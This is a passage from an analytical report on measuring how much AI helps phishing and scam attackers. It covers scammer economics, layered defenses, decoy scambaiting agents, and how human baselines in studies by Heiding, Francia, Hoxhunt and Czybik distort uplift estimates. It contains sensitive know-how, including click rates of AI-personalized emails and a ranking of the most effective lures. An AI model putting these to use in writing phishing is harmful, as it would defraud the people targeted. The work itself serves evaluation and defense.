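| Victims | 50 | 30 |
| Harm to victims | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $50 to follow up | −$400,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to follow up | $90,000 | $59,500 |

When following up on a reply costs $50, only the absurd story makes money. The plausible story becomes more profitable once that cost falls below about $4.20. A scammer who switches to it at that point gets 50 victims instead of 30, while the share of replies that end in a payment drops from 6% to 0.5%.

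This may not be why real scammers mention Nigeria. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails but had no data on which ones make money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and fail, while a few scammers with better stories do well. The commentary also suggests that newcomers copy friends and relatives who succeeded with the same story, and that a local story is easier to back up, since some victims travel to check the deal and a gang can more easily supply a fake minister in its own country. These explanations can all be partly true. If they are, the arithmetic about costly replies still holds, but the Nigerian emails are weaker evidence that scammers behave as the model predicts.

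*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that follow-up costs make scammers turn people away. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which run romance scams that end in a fake investment. Because gaining someone's trust takes weeks or months, workers ask early on about jobs, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. However, they open with ordinary approaches, such as a text apparently sent to a wrong number, and screen people through conversation. The interviews therefore support the idea that labor costs limit the number of victims, but not that scammers choose absurd lures to save labor.

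Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that if a chatbot can handle the replies, a scammer no longer needs to put off everyone except the most gullible. The scammer can use a subtler story that far more people might believe, and let the chatbot talk to everyone who replies.

Insiders from romance-baiting compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI to run the follow-up conversations. The researchers expect this to change as AI prices fall. All 34 insiders they questioned about AI from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. The 87% of staff who find victims and win their trust do scripted text work that a model could take over. Senior staff handle the final extraction of money, and the researchers expect that to remain a human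 job. Senior staff spend time only on people who have already got through the screening, so keeping them would limit the savings less than it might seem.

### Competition for the same victims

Attackers with the same tools can all benefit from a lower cost per attack, and they draw on the same pool of victims. Suppose rivals reach half of the viable targets in the $10 example first, leaving a density of about 0.5%. The best slope doubles to about 22, and on Herley's curve the attacker then goes after only 21% of the remaining viable targets, or about 1,070 people instead of 3,400. Halving the pool reduces the attacker's victims by more than two-thirds because the remaining targets are also harder to find.

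Competition can also reduce the value of a successful attack. Herley compares scalable attacks to mass production, which turns a product into a commodity and drives down its price. If criminals steal more bank passwords than they can cash out, each password is worth less to them.

Total harm need not fall, since the rivals have taken money from victims the first attacker missed, but competition does limit it. In the example, 10,000 viable targets can lose $100 each, or $1 million in total, and attackers working by hand already take $340,000. Cheaper attacks alone could therefore at most triple the harm, even if the number of messages rose a thousandfold. Harm could rise further only if AI made more people viable targets, or helped attackers take more from each victim or deceive the same people repeatedly. Repeated deception is plausible, since Herley notes that people who have fallen for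 a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up scam that offers to recover their money.

### How defenders respond

Attacks on millions of people are hard to hide. Herley argues that a successful one therefore attracts rival criminals and prompts defenders to improve their defenses. Heiding and colleagues also caution that the large profits they calculate for AI phishing may last only until people adapt.

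In the ROC model, a filter that blocks nine out of ten attacks cuts victim density by a factor of ten, but the number of victims can fall much further. For an attack with G/C = 20 and an AUC of 0.9, Herley finds that lowering the density from 1% to 0.1% reduces the number of victims about 45-fold, because attackers also give up on all but the best prospects. Filters vary a lot in how many attacks they catch. When Heiding and colleagues tested two models as detectors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all 51 AI-written emails aimed at real people, while GPT-4o caught 15%.

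Defenders can also add more layers of protection. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, models an attacker who has to get past every layer. If there are n independent defenses, each fails with probability p, and the attacker makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

**L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ**

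If an attack must get past three defenses that each fail independently 10% of the time, one attempt has a 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, chance of success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fourth such defense lowers that chance to under 10%, and the attacker would need 10,000 attempts to bring it back to 63%. A few extra defenses can therefore offset a very large increase in the number of attacks.

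The advantage shrinks if attackers learn. In another version of Lohn's model, a defense that an attacker has beaten once stays beaten. The average number of failures before the attacker gets through is n(1 − p)/p, which is 27 for the three defenses and 36 for four. The fourth defense adds nine failures instead of multiplying them by about ten, so defenders have to rely on catching the attacker along the way. Lohn also notes that attack speed is limited because the attacker has to wait for a person to act on a phishing email, however fast a machine writes it.

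These results apply better to a company network than to a household. They assume that defenses fail independently, but a convincing scam can defeat several at once. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* that a victim persuaded to make a payment uses the correct password on the usual device, so the bank's ordinary checks find nothing wrong. Another check of the same kind would add little protection.

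### Decoy victims

Attackers lose money on people who never pay, so Herley suggested adding plausible but worthless targets to the population. Hobbyists already waste scammers' time by hand, and language models could do it in bulk. The number of decoys needed depends on the attacker's costs. If an attack costs $10 and a victim yields $100, nine decoys cancel out the profit from one viable target. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $1, defenders need 99 decoys, eleven times as many, although AI also makes the decoys cheaper to run.

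Satyam and colleagues modeled a contest in which both sides use automated agents. The scammer doesn't know whether the other party is a real victim or a decoy, and updates its estimate after each message. It loses 5 points for every turn it spends on a decoy, loses 20 if it gives up and gains 100 if a victim pays. The researchers calculated the best strategies and simulated 2,000 conversations at each setting. The scammer's average profit became negative once decoys made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of its conversations. Real victims remained about as vulnerable at most decoy levels, but the scammer met fewer of them.

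More than half is a large share for decoys, and a scammer can reduce it by contacting more people. When the same number of decoys was spread over eight times as many contacts, the scammer's average payoff rose from 27.3 points to 51.8. Cutting the cost of each turn to one-eighth raised it from 29.3 to 40.1. Processing contacts eight times faster left the payoff per conversation almost unchanged, but the scammer ran out of mule accounts (bank accounts used to pass on stolen money) in about two hours instead of sixteen.

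The scammer ran out of mule accounts by the end of every simulated campaign because the researchers provided only 50 and no way to get more, while the defenders had 1,000 email identities. The researchers say the thresholds depend on the settings they chose and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the ordinary skeptics who make up most of Herley's population. Skeptics waste a scammer's time too, so if enough of them replied, the scammer could start losing money at a much lower share of decoys.

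## Choosing the human attackers to compare against

The examples so far used made-up click rates and costs for the human attackers. To replace these with real figures, an evaluator has to measure a human baseline. Researchers cannot easily recruit working criminals, so they use security professionals, students or themselves as stand-ins.

If the stand-ins are less persuasive, slower or more expensive than real attackers, the evaluator will underestimate the harm without AI and so overestimate marginal uplift. If they are better or cheaper than real attackers, the evaluator will underestimate uplift. Suppose an attacker has a fixed list of 1,000 employees at one company and would get 20% of them to click with or without an AI system, so the AI adds no clicks. An evaluator whose stand-ins are hurried students with a 10% click rate will report that AI doubles the attacker's success, while one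 who hires an elite team with a 30% click rate will report that AI reduces it by a third.

### When a human and an AI get the same click rate

The experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in which human experts and AI both had click rates of 54%, shows how much the comparison depends on which human attackers are chosen. It first appeared as a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and *Expert Systems with Applications* published a revised version in June 2026.

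The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. A spreadsheet function assigned them at random to four groups.

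| Group | What each person received | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The same adapted spam email, advertising a paid research workshop | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | The same expert-written email, inviting students to join research projects | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI | An individual email by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on an automated search for information about that person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
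| AI with human help | An individual AI email that researchers checked and sometimes edited | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The click counts here are worked out from the published percentages.

Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as "on par" with the human experts' emails, but the groups are too small to show this. The standard error of the difference between two click rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is

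**√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

The standard error of the difference between the AI and human expert groups is 14 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±28 points. The AI email could be anywhere from 28 points worse than the expert email to 27 points better.

The experiment does show that the AI emails got more clicks than the control email. The gap is 42 percentage points, with an interval from about 20 to 65. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect. Showing that two click rates are nearly equal takes far more people. To shrink the interval to ±5 points, each group would need about 760 people.

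The human and the AI also did different jobs, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. The AI looked up each person and wrote to them about their own work, while the expert wrote a single email that would make sense to students in any field. The researchers classed the expert's email as "semi-personalized", meaning that it drew on facts such as where someone studies, and the AI's emails as "hyper-personalized", meaning that they drew on projects, interests and collaborators. The experiment therefore did not measure how well an expert could do by researching one person and writing to them alone. Researching each person might have helped the expert too, since personalized AI emails had almost three times the click rate of generic emails in the larger trial by Czybik and colleagues.

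The 54% is therefore probably lower than an expert's best work would achieve, which makes the AI look better by comparison. But it may be higher than one shared email would usually achieve. Heiding and colleagues say that the email worked well for a small group from universities but would probably do worse with a larger and more varied audience.

The click rate and labor cost for human attackers also come from different kinds of work. Working on each recipient individually took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, but the 54% click rate came from the shared email. In their profit model, the human expert spends 30 minutes on every recipient, although half an hour spent on one email for 24 people is only 75 seconds each. Combining the cost of individual work with the click rate of a shared email makes human attackers look less efficient than they are, which overstates AI's uplift.

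The journal version kept the same click rates but made their weaknesses easier to see. It added 95% confidence intervals for each group, calculated by a method suited to small samples. For both the human expert and the AI, the interval ran from about 35% to just over 70%. The journal version also moved its description of a formatting error from the preprint's appendix into the main results. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as the expert intended it. With so few people, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. But if the error did attract clicks, the intended human baseline was well below the reported 54%.

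Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, a detail that appears in the preprint but not in the revised account of the results. Some of the other 41 may never have seen their email, which would have lowered the click rate in every group.

### Skill and the number of authors

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had found humans well ahead. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent emails about Starbucks to 112 people recruited at a university. (The study later appeared in a journal as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024).) They reported click rates as ranges:

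| How the researchers produced the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| People following the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing deceptive messages | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad | 43–81% |

Heiding and colleagues take the difference between the two studies as evidence that AI had become better at deception. This is plausible, since by their own grading 71% of the AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. But the click rate for the human attackers' emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%. If it had stayed at 69%, the 2024 AI emails would still have been 15 points behind. The lure, the volunteers and the amount of personalization all changed between the studies, so an evaluator cannot attribute all of the narrowing of the gap to better AI.

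IBM also tested ChatGPT against human phishers in 2023. VentureBeat, in a headline that Heiding and colleagues cite, called the AI's emails "nearly as convincing" as a human's. Readers cannot estimate uplift from such a verdict without knowing who the human was and how long the writing took.

Students are at the other end of the skill range. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 99 undergraduates at Brigham Young University. The students were studying cybersecurity or taking an honors course on deception, and had some instruction and practice in phishing. A journal published a revised version of this pilot study in August 2026.

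The researchers used printed text messages instead of deceiving anyone with live ones. Twenty-five people who had agreed to share personal information each received 12 messages written for them, six by students and six by GPT-4. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point above which they would intend to click. They did not yet know that the messages were simulated phishing.

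The participants placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' messages above the mark. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favor to 16.3 points in GPT-4's favor, so the pilot does not show which were more convincing. Francia and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The average rankings were almost identical, at 6.41 for GPT-4 and 6.59 for the students, where 1 is the most convincing. The pilot measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a message arrives on their phone.

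Evaluators can reasonably use students as the baseline for beginners and experts as the baseline for professional fraud teams. Comparing AI with students will overstate how much it adds to a professional team's success, and comparing it with experts will understate how much it adds to a beginner's.

Researchers can also change the apparent skill of the human attackers by screening their messages. The students submitted 363 messages, and the researchers kept the 246 that met a minimum standard. It was reasonable to reject messages that were incomplete or did not ask the reader to click, but a real beginner might have sent some of them. The screening therefore probably made the students look more skilled than they were and reduced the apparent uplift for beginners.

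The number of authors matters as well as their skill. Some people are much better at this than others, and sending one person's email to more recipients does not reveal how another person would have done. Suppose m authors share n recipients equally, p is the average click rate, and authors' true click rates vary with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the human baseline is then

**√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/n)**

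If the average success rate (p) is 50%, the standard deviation between authors (σ) is 10 points and there are 1,000 recipients, the standard error is about 10 points with one author and 2.5 points with 25 authors. With one author, it would still be about 10 points after a million emails. Using one author, or a single email as Heiding and colleagues did for their human group, can therefore make the estimate of uplift much too high or much too low. If the evaluator tries out several authors and keeps only the best, the baseline will be too high for typical attackers and the estimated uplift will be too low.

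### Time, information and the choice of lure

The students in the BYU pilot had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, or less than four minutes each if they wrote all four. Some of their work looks rushed. Their messages averaged 238 characters, compared with 338 for GPT-4. Most of the students (71%) typed a placeholder instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced the placeholders with generic shortened links. Ten of the 25 participants then said that shortened links made them suspicious. Only one of GPT-4's messages had a placeholder, so this problem affected almost only the students' messages.

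Longer messages were also more likely to be above the participants' mark. When Francia and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, the odds of an intended click for GPT-4 fell from 1.43 to 1.16 times the odds for the students. They did not assign lengths at random, so this does not prove that longer messages work better. Still, students with more time might have written longer messages and closed some of the gap.

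Giving stand-ins too little time makes them less persuasive, which overstates the AI's advantage per message. But giving them too much can also overstate uplift, because it makes human attacks look more expensive than they need to be. These invented figures show why:

| Time per message | Click rate | Messages per hour | Clicks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes | 16% | 4 | 0.64 |
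| 30 minutes | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |

An attacker with many possible targets would spend five minutes on each, while one who needs to deceive a particular finance director might spend much longer. An evaluator who tested only 30-minute messages would underestimate the first attacker's clicks per hour by two-thirds. It is better to test several time limits, then use the one that fits the attacker.

The evaluator also has to decide what the human attackers and the AI know about their targets. In the BYU pilot, the students and GPT-4 worked from the same facts, which the participants had supplied in a survey. This is a fair way to compare writing, but it leaves out research, which took more than twice as long as writing when Heiding and colleagues did the whole job by hand. A study that supplies the facts therefore omits much of the work that AI could save and will tend to understate uplift. Letting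 the AI search the web while the humans work only from a name and a job title will tend to overstate it.

The human and AI writers in the pilot couldn't check their guesses about the targets, and some were wrong. Two participants rejected messages that mentioned colleagues who did not exist. Another dismissed a question about payments because payments were not part of their job. An attacker with a search engine and a few more minutes might have avoided these mistakes, so testing writers without ordinary research tools can make both humans and AI look less effective than they would be in practice.

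To estimate uplift, an evaluator should give each side the tools it would have in practice and count the time spent using them. For a no-AI baseline, the humans should be allowed to use search engines, social media and perhaps a ready-made phishing kit, but not a chatbot. The evaluator also needs a way to enforce the ban, for example by supervising the writing sessions. If some of the humans secretly use a chatbot, the baseline will include part of the AI's contribution and the estimated uplift will be too low.

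Real attackers also choose their own topics, whereas the BYU researchers assigned each message one of three: the participant's job, a hobby, or something the participant owned and had posted about on social media. The participants placed 38% of the job-related messages above their mark, but only 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about possessions. An attacker who knew or learned this would presumably write about work most of the time.

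The BYU researchers assigned the lure, as Heiding and colleagues did with Starbucks. This makes it easier to compare the quality of the writing, because neither side can gain an advantage by choosing a better story. But a fixed lure will overstate uplift if experienced humans choose better lures than the AI, and understate it if the AI chooses better ones. An evaluator could test for this by running the comparison twice, once with assigned lures and once with each side choosing its own.

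### Pay and practice

The BYU students received extra credit for taking part, whether or not anyone found their messages convincing, while a criminal earns nothing from a bad message. A fixed reward gives stand-ins little reason to try hard, which probably lowers the human baseline and makes uplift look larger.

A bonus for each click would be closer to a criminal's incentives, but only if the writers also have a reason to save time. Otherwise they may spend an hour polishing a message that a real attacker would finish in ten minutes. One solution is to give each writer a fixed number of hours and a list of targets, pay for every click, and let the writer decide how to divide the time. This also shows how people trade quality against volume, which a fixed time limit for each message would not show.

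Practice may matter more than pay. Attackers can see which messages get replies and adjust the rest. But in experiments, the AI often gets most of the practice. Heiding and colleagues refined the instructions for their AI tool through "extensive testing and feedback" and compared several models before choosing one. The imbalance was much smaller in the BYU pilot, because GPT-4 worked from a simple prompt with the same structure as the students' instructions. Comparing an AI system that developers have tuned for months with people making their first attempt will overstate uplift. A fairer trial would give humans and AI the same number of practice rounds on one set of recipients, show both the results, and then test both on new recipients.

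The best-known commercial comparison, Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), has several problems, including uneven practice. Hoxhunt sells phishing training to companies and sends simulated attacks to their employees. It compared AI with its own human red teams (security staff who imitate attackers) by the share of employees who clicked.

| Date | AI | Human red teams | Difference in points | Relative difference |
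|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | −1.3 | −31% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | −0.2 | −9% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | +0.53 | +24% |

The 24% advantage in March 2025 amounts to about five extra clicks per 1,000 emails. A difference that small could still matter to an attacker who sends millions of messages. It is also unlikely to be due to chance if the human side sent anywhere near as many emails as the AI side's 70,000. A bigger concern is that the two sides may not have done comparable work. Hoxhunt refined its AI agent between rounds, and describes no similar effort to improve the human teams' methods. The agent also had information about each employee, such as their role and country. One of its two tasks was to improve attacks that humans had already written, so the people who wrote those attacks may deserve part of the credit for some of its clicks.

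Hoxhunt says that AI's performance relative to humans improved by 55% between 2023 and 2025, which is the change in percentage points from −31% to +24%. Over that period, the AI's click rate fell slightly while the human rate dropped by almost half, so AI overtook humans because the human rate fell. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the absolute rates because it switched from a single ChatGPT prompt to an AI agent in 2024, but the switch makes the relative rates hard to compare too. The last two rounds are better evidence of progress because both used the agent. Between them, the AI's click rate rose by about a third in a few months while the human rate barely moved.

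The November 2024 round also suggests that whether AI or human attackers do better depends on who receives the emails. The AI was better at fooling people who were new to the training, while the human teams did better against employees with more than six months of it. A company whose staff are mostly well trained would not see this difference in a single average. Hoxhunt sells the agent it tested as part of its training service, so independent replication would be especially useful.

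### Reporting a human baseline

Journalists tend to leave out details about the humans when they summarize these studies. In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones. The researchers' names and the figures of 28% and 21% show that the article describes the 25-person pilot. But it reports stated intentions as if people had actually been fooled, and it omits that the difference was not statistically significant and that the human authors were students in a hurry. The headline of the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) was more cautious, calling AI "an effective tool in phishing scams".

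KSL also reported that AI "matched or outperformed" humans in 80% of cases, but the counts in the journal article put the figure at 72%. GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better with seven, and six were ties. By the same measure, the students matched or beat GPT-4 52% of the time. The researchers have become more careful in their claims since an earlier abstract, Francia's *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, which said that people often found the AI messages more convincing.

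Inquirer's *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* makes a simpler mistake about the Heiding experiment. It compares the AI's 54% click rate with the 12% for "generic, manmade emails", which were the adapted spam sent to the control group. That 12% may be a fair baseline for an attacker who would otherwise send spam, but the human experts in the same experiment matched the AI.

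An evaluator can make such mistakes less likely, and let others reuse the results, by publishing the following:

- who the human authors were, how the evaluator recruited them, and which real attackers they represent
- the number of authors, the number of messages each one wrote, and the spread of click rates between authors
- the time per target, with research and writing listed separately, including time spent on messages that nobody sent
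- the facts and tools available to each side, and how the evaluator kept AI out of the human group
- how much the authors earned, and whether their pay depended on clicks
- who chose the lure, and whether each recipient got an individual message or a shared one
- how much practice and feedback each side had before the test
- how many messages the evaluator rejected or edited on each side, and any errors in the messages that went out
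- who received the messages, how much phishing training they had, and whether the results count real clicks or stated intentions
- the exact AI model and the date of the test
- the difference between the human and AI click rates in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval, next to any relative figure

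## Running a phishing field experiment and reading its results

In a field experiment, the human attackers' messages arrive in people's real inboxes during ordinary work. The evaluator can record what people actually do, but has less control over the conditions than in a laboratory.

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest field experiment on AI-personalized phishing and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. It is a useful example because they published enough of their raw counts for others to redo the analysis. Reanalyzing those counts suggests that AI personalization increased clicks, but by less than the headline figure of 2.74 times as many.

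### How the trial worked

The researchers sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. The trial had four arms (groups given different treatments).

| Arm | Email | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI-personalized | An individual email by language models, based on public information about the recipient | 3,310 |
| Human-personalized | An individual email by one senior researcher, based on the same kind of information | 100 |
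| Generic AI | One invitation by GPT-4o to a survey on the university's internal communication | 2,165 |
| Generic human | One password-reset message, adapted from the university's earlier training | 2,166 |

Before assigning people to arms, the researchers looked up every email address on the web. They found public information on 4,010 people and none on the other 3,731. Emails to those 3,731 couldn't be personalized, so the researchers split them at random between the two generic arms. They picked 100 of the 4,010 at random for the human-personalized arm, then sorted the rest into three similar-sized groups by the length of the profile the AI had written about each person. In each group, 100 people got the generic AI email, 100 got the generic human email and everyone else got an AI-personalized email.

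For each person, the human author spent five minutes reading up to five websites and two minutes writing the email, and chose from the same invented senders as the AI. All 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes. Unlike the expert in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, this author did the same job as the AI, so the two click rates are easier to compare.

The trial used small AI models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), running on the researchers' own hardware. This kept staff data private and matched the setup of an attacker who wants to leave no trace with an AI company. In a small test with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models did, so the trial probably understates what AI could do at the time. The researchers also describe the human emails as an upper bound for better models, but nothing in the trial supports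 that, since a model could in principle outdo one person working for seven minutes.

All staff received a briefing a week before the first phishing email. It linked to training materials, announced an exercise without giving dates, and told staff to delete suspicious emails and not to click on their links. The phishing emails went out during working hours over two weeks, and there was a debriefing a week after the last one.

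People who expect phishing probably click less. BIFOLD lists the briefing among the reasons the true effect of AI personalization may be larger. This reasoning makes sense for click rates, but the briefing could have moved the ratio between two arms either way. If it helped staff spot a password-reset scam more than a personal invitation, it would have exaggerated the benefit of personalization.

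The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter. An exemption lets evaluators measure how people respond without the filter blocking emails, but it can lead them to overestimate how many emails a real attacker would get through. The overestimate may be small here, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to their attacks. However, they note that a filter could have recognized the repeated sender names once someone had noticed the campaign.

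### Counting the clicks

The click rates below are shares of delivered emails, and the 95% intervals use the Wilson method, which works well when clicks are rare.

| Arm | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-personalized | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Human-personalized | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 17–34% |
| Generic AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
| Generic human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |

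The published click rate for AI-personalized emails is 10.0%. The researchers say they divide by emails delivered, but 10.0% is 330 divided by the 3,310 emails sent. The other three rates in their main table do use delivered emails. The mistake makes little difference here, but it could matter a lot in a trial where many emails bounce.

Human-personalized emails got 2.3 times as many clicks per delivered email as AI-personalized ones, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.4. This is the best-controlled comparison in the trial, because the researchers drew both groups of recipients from people with public profiles and used the same senders for both kinds of email. The interval accounts for chance differences between recipients but not for differences in skill between human writers.

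Dividing clicks by delivered emails has its own weakness, because an email's wording or timing can affect whether it arrives. Among staff with public profiles, 96% of AI-personalized emails got through, compared with 94% of generic human emails and 88% of generic AI emails. The researchers assigned these people at random, so inactive addresses should have been about equally common in each arm. A gap as large as the one between the two generic emails would arise by chance less than one time in 100. An evaluator can check whether this matters by also dividing clicks by emails sent, which barely changes the comparisons between arms in this case.

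Security software can also produce clicks when it opens links to check them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. During two early months, a wrong setting let Microsoft's software visit some of the links, so the researchers deleted every click from a Microsoft network address. They also dropped accounts that nobody had logged into during the study, since nobody was reading the emails sent to them.

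False clicks make the ratio between two arms' click rates look smaller. Suppose 4% of people click on one email and 10% click on another, and a scanner adds about two percentage points to both rates. The rates become 6% and 12%, so the second email seems to do twice as well instead of 2.5 times as well, though the difference in percentage points stays the same. An evaluator can estimate the number of false clicks by sending a few emails to accounts that nobody uses.

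### Comparing like with like

According to the paper, personalization yields 2.74 times the click rate of traditional methods. This figure matches the rate for all personalized emails (354 of 3,276, or 10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic emails (144 of 3,653, or 3.9%). The personalized group includes the 24 clicks on emails written by the human researcher, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. BIFOLD's announcement gives a 2.4-fold gain, which matches the published 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the generic human email.

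A bigger problem with both ratios is that they compare different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalized email had a public profile, while about 86% of the people assigned to the generic arms had none. Staff with profiles clicked on 5.9% of generic emails, and those without clicked on 3.6%, so part of the apparent gain from personalization comes from this difference between the groups. People with no public presence may use their university accounts less.

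The 600 people with profiles whom the researchers set aside for generic emails make a fairer comparison possible.

| Email to staff with public profiles | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | AI-personalized rate as a multiple of this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-personalized | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | n/a |
| Generic AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) |
| Generic human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5) |

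AI personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1, depending on which generic email it is compared with. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of 0.003 for the comparison with the human-written generic email and 0.065 for the comparison with the AI-written one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two emails were equally effective. Combining the generic emails gives a factor of 1.8, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.5. Personalization very probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

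The gain also varied with the amount of public information.

| Length of profile | AI-personalized | Generic emails combined | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 (3.4 to 11.1) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 (1.3 to 9.5) |
| High | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 (−2.7 to 4.5) |

Personalization added almost nothing for the people with the longest profiles. The gain for everyone else was about five points larger, with an interval from roughly one to ten points.

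Czybik and colleagues expected the opposite, since more information should allow better personalization. They found that models given long profiles paraphrased more and drifted from the facts about the person. In the high group, 70% of emails shared at most a tenth of their most common words with the profile, compared with 65% in the low group and 62% in the medium group. These differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halved. Staff with long profiles may also receive more genuine invitations to conferences and collaborations, and so ignore more of them. They clicked on a generic email about as often as other staff, which suggests that they were not more careful in general, but only 183 of them received one.

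Warnings between colleagues could also exaggerate the measured gain from personalization. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested phishing emails on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked. When thousands of people get the same message, one warning can protect all of them, but a warning about an email written for one person helps others less. Czybik and colleagues do not measure how far warnings spread at the university.

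### Separating the author from the lure

The two generic emails had similar click rates, at 3.7% for the AI's and 4.1% for the human one. But the AI email was a survey invitation, and the human email was a password reset. With one lure per arm, the trial cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of the lure, so the similar rates do not show that AI and humans are equally good at generic phishing. The survey could have been the better story and the AI the worse writer, with the two effects canceling out.

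The password reset email may also have been at a disadvantage because the university had used similar messages in earlier training. In 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked on two password lures there, so staff may have learned to recognize them. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4o wrote three candidate emails and the researchers chose the one that best fit their experiment.

Ho and colleagues' results show how much a lure can matter. The medical center sent its staff ten different phishing emails over eight months.

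| Subject of the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Login account | 1.9% |
| Enrollment in benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared document | 9.0% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The best lure got 17 times as many clicks as the worst. Even lures on similar subjects, such as benefits enrollment and vacation policy, got very different results. The training the study was evaluating reduced the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. NIST slides show a wider range of click rates in other phishing exercises, from 3.2% to 49.3%.

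If an evaluator gave one of these ten lures to an AI and another to a human, the rates would differ by more than two percentage points in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, even if the AI and the human wrote equally well. Adding recipients would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the two lures' effect more precise.

This also limits what the trial by Czybik and colleagues can show about personalization. The trial compared AI-personalized emails on many topics with only two generic emails. The same AI-personalized emails might have seemed less effective than generic ones if the comparison had been with a generic email as effective as the vacation-policy one.

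### Rating lures with the Phish Scale

Researchers can make lures more comparable by rating how hard each one is to detect. NIST developed the Phish Scale for this purpose, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to use it.

The first step is to count cues, which are features that might reveal that an email is phishing. Emails with fewer cues are harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, a disguised link, a generic greeting and a sense of urgency. One to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

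The second step measures premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

1. how closely the email mimics a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs
3. how well it fits current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. how much it makes people worry about not clicking
5. how much training or warning people have had about this kind of email

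The alignment rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong.
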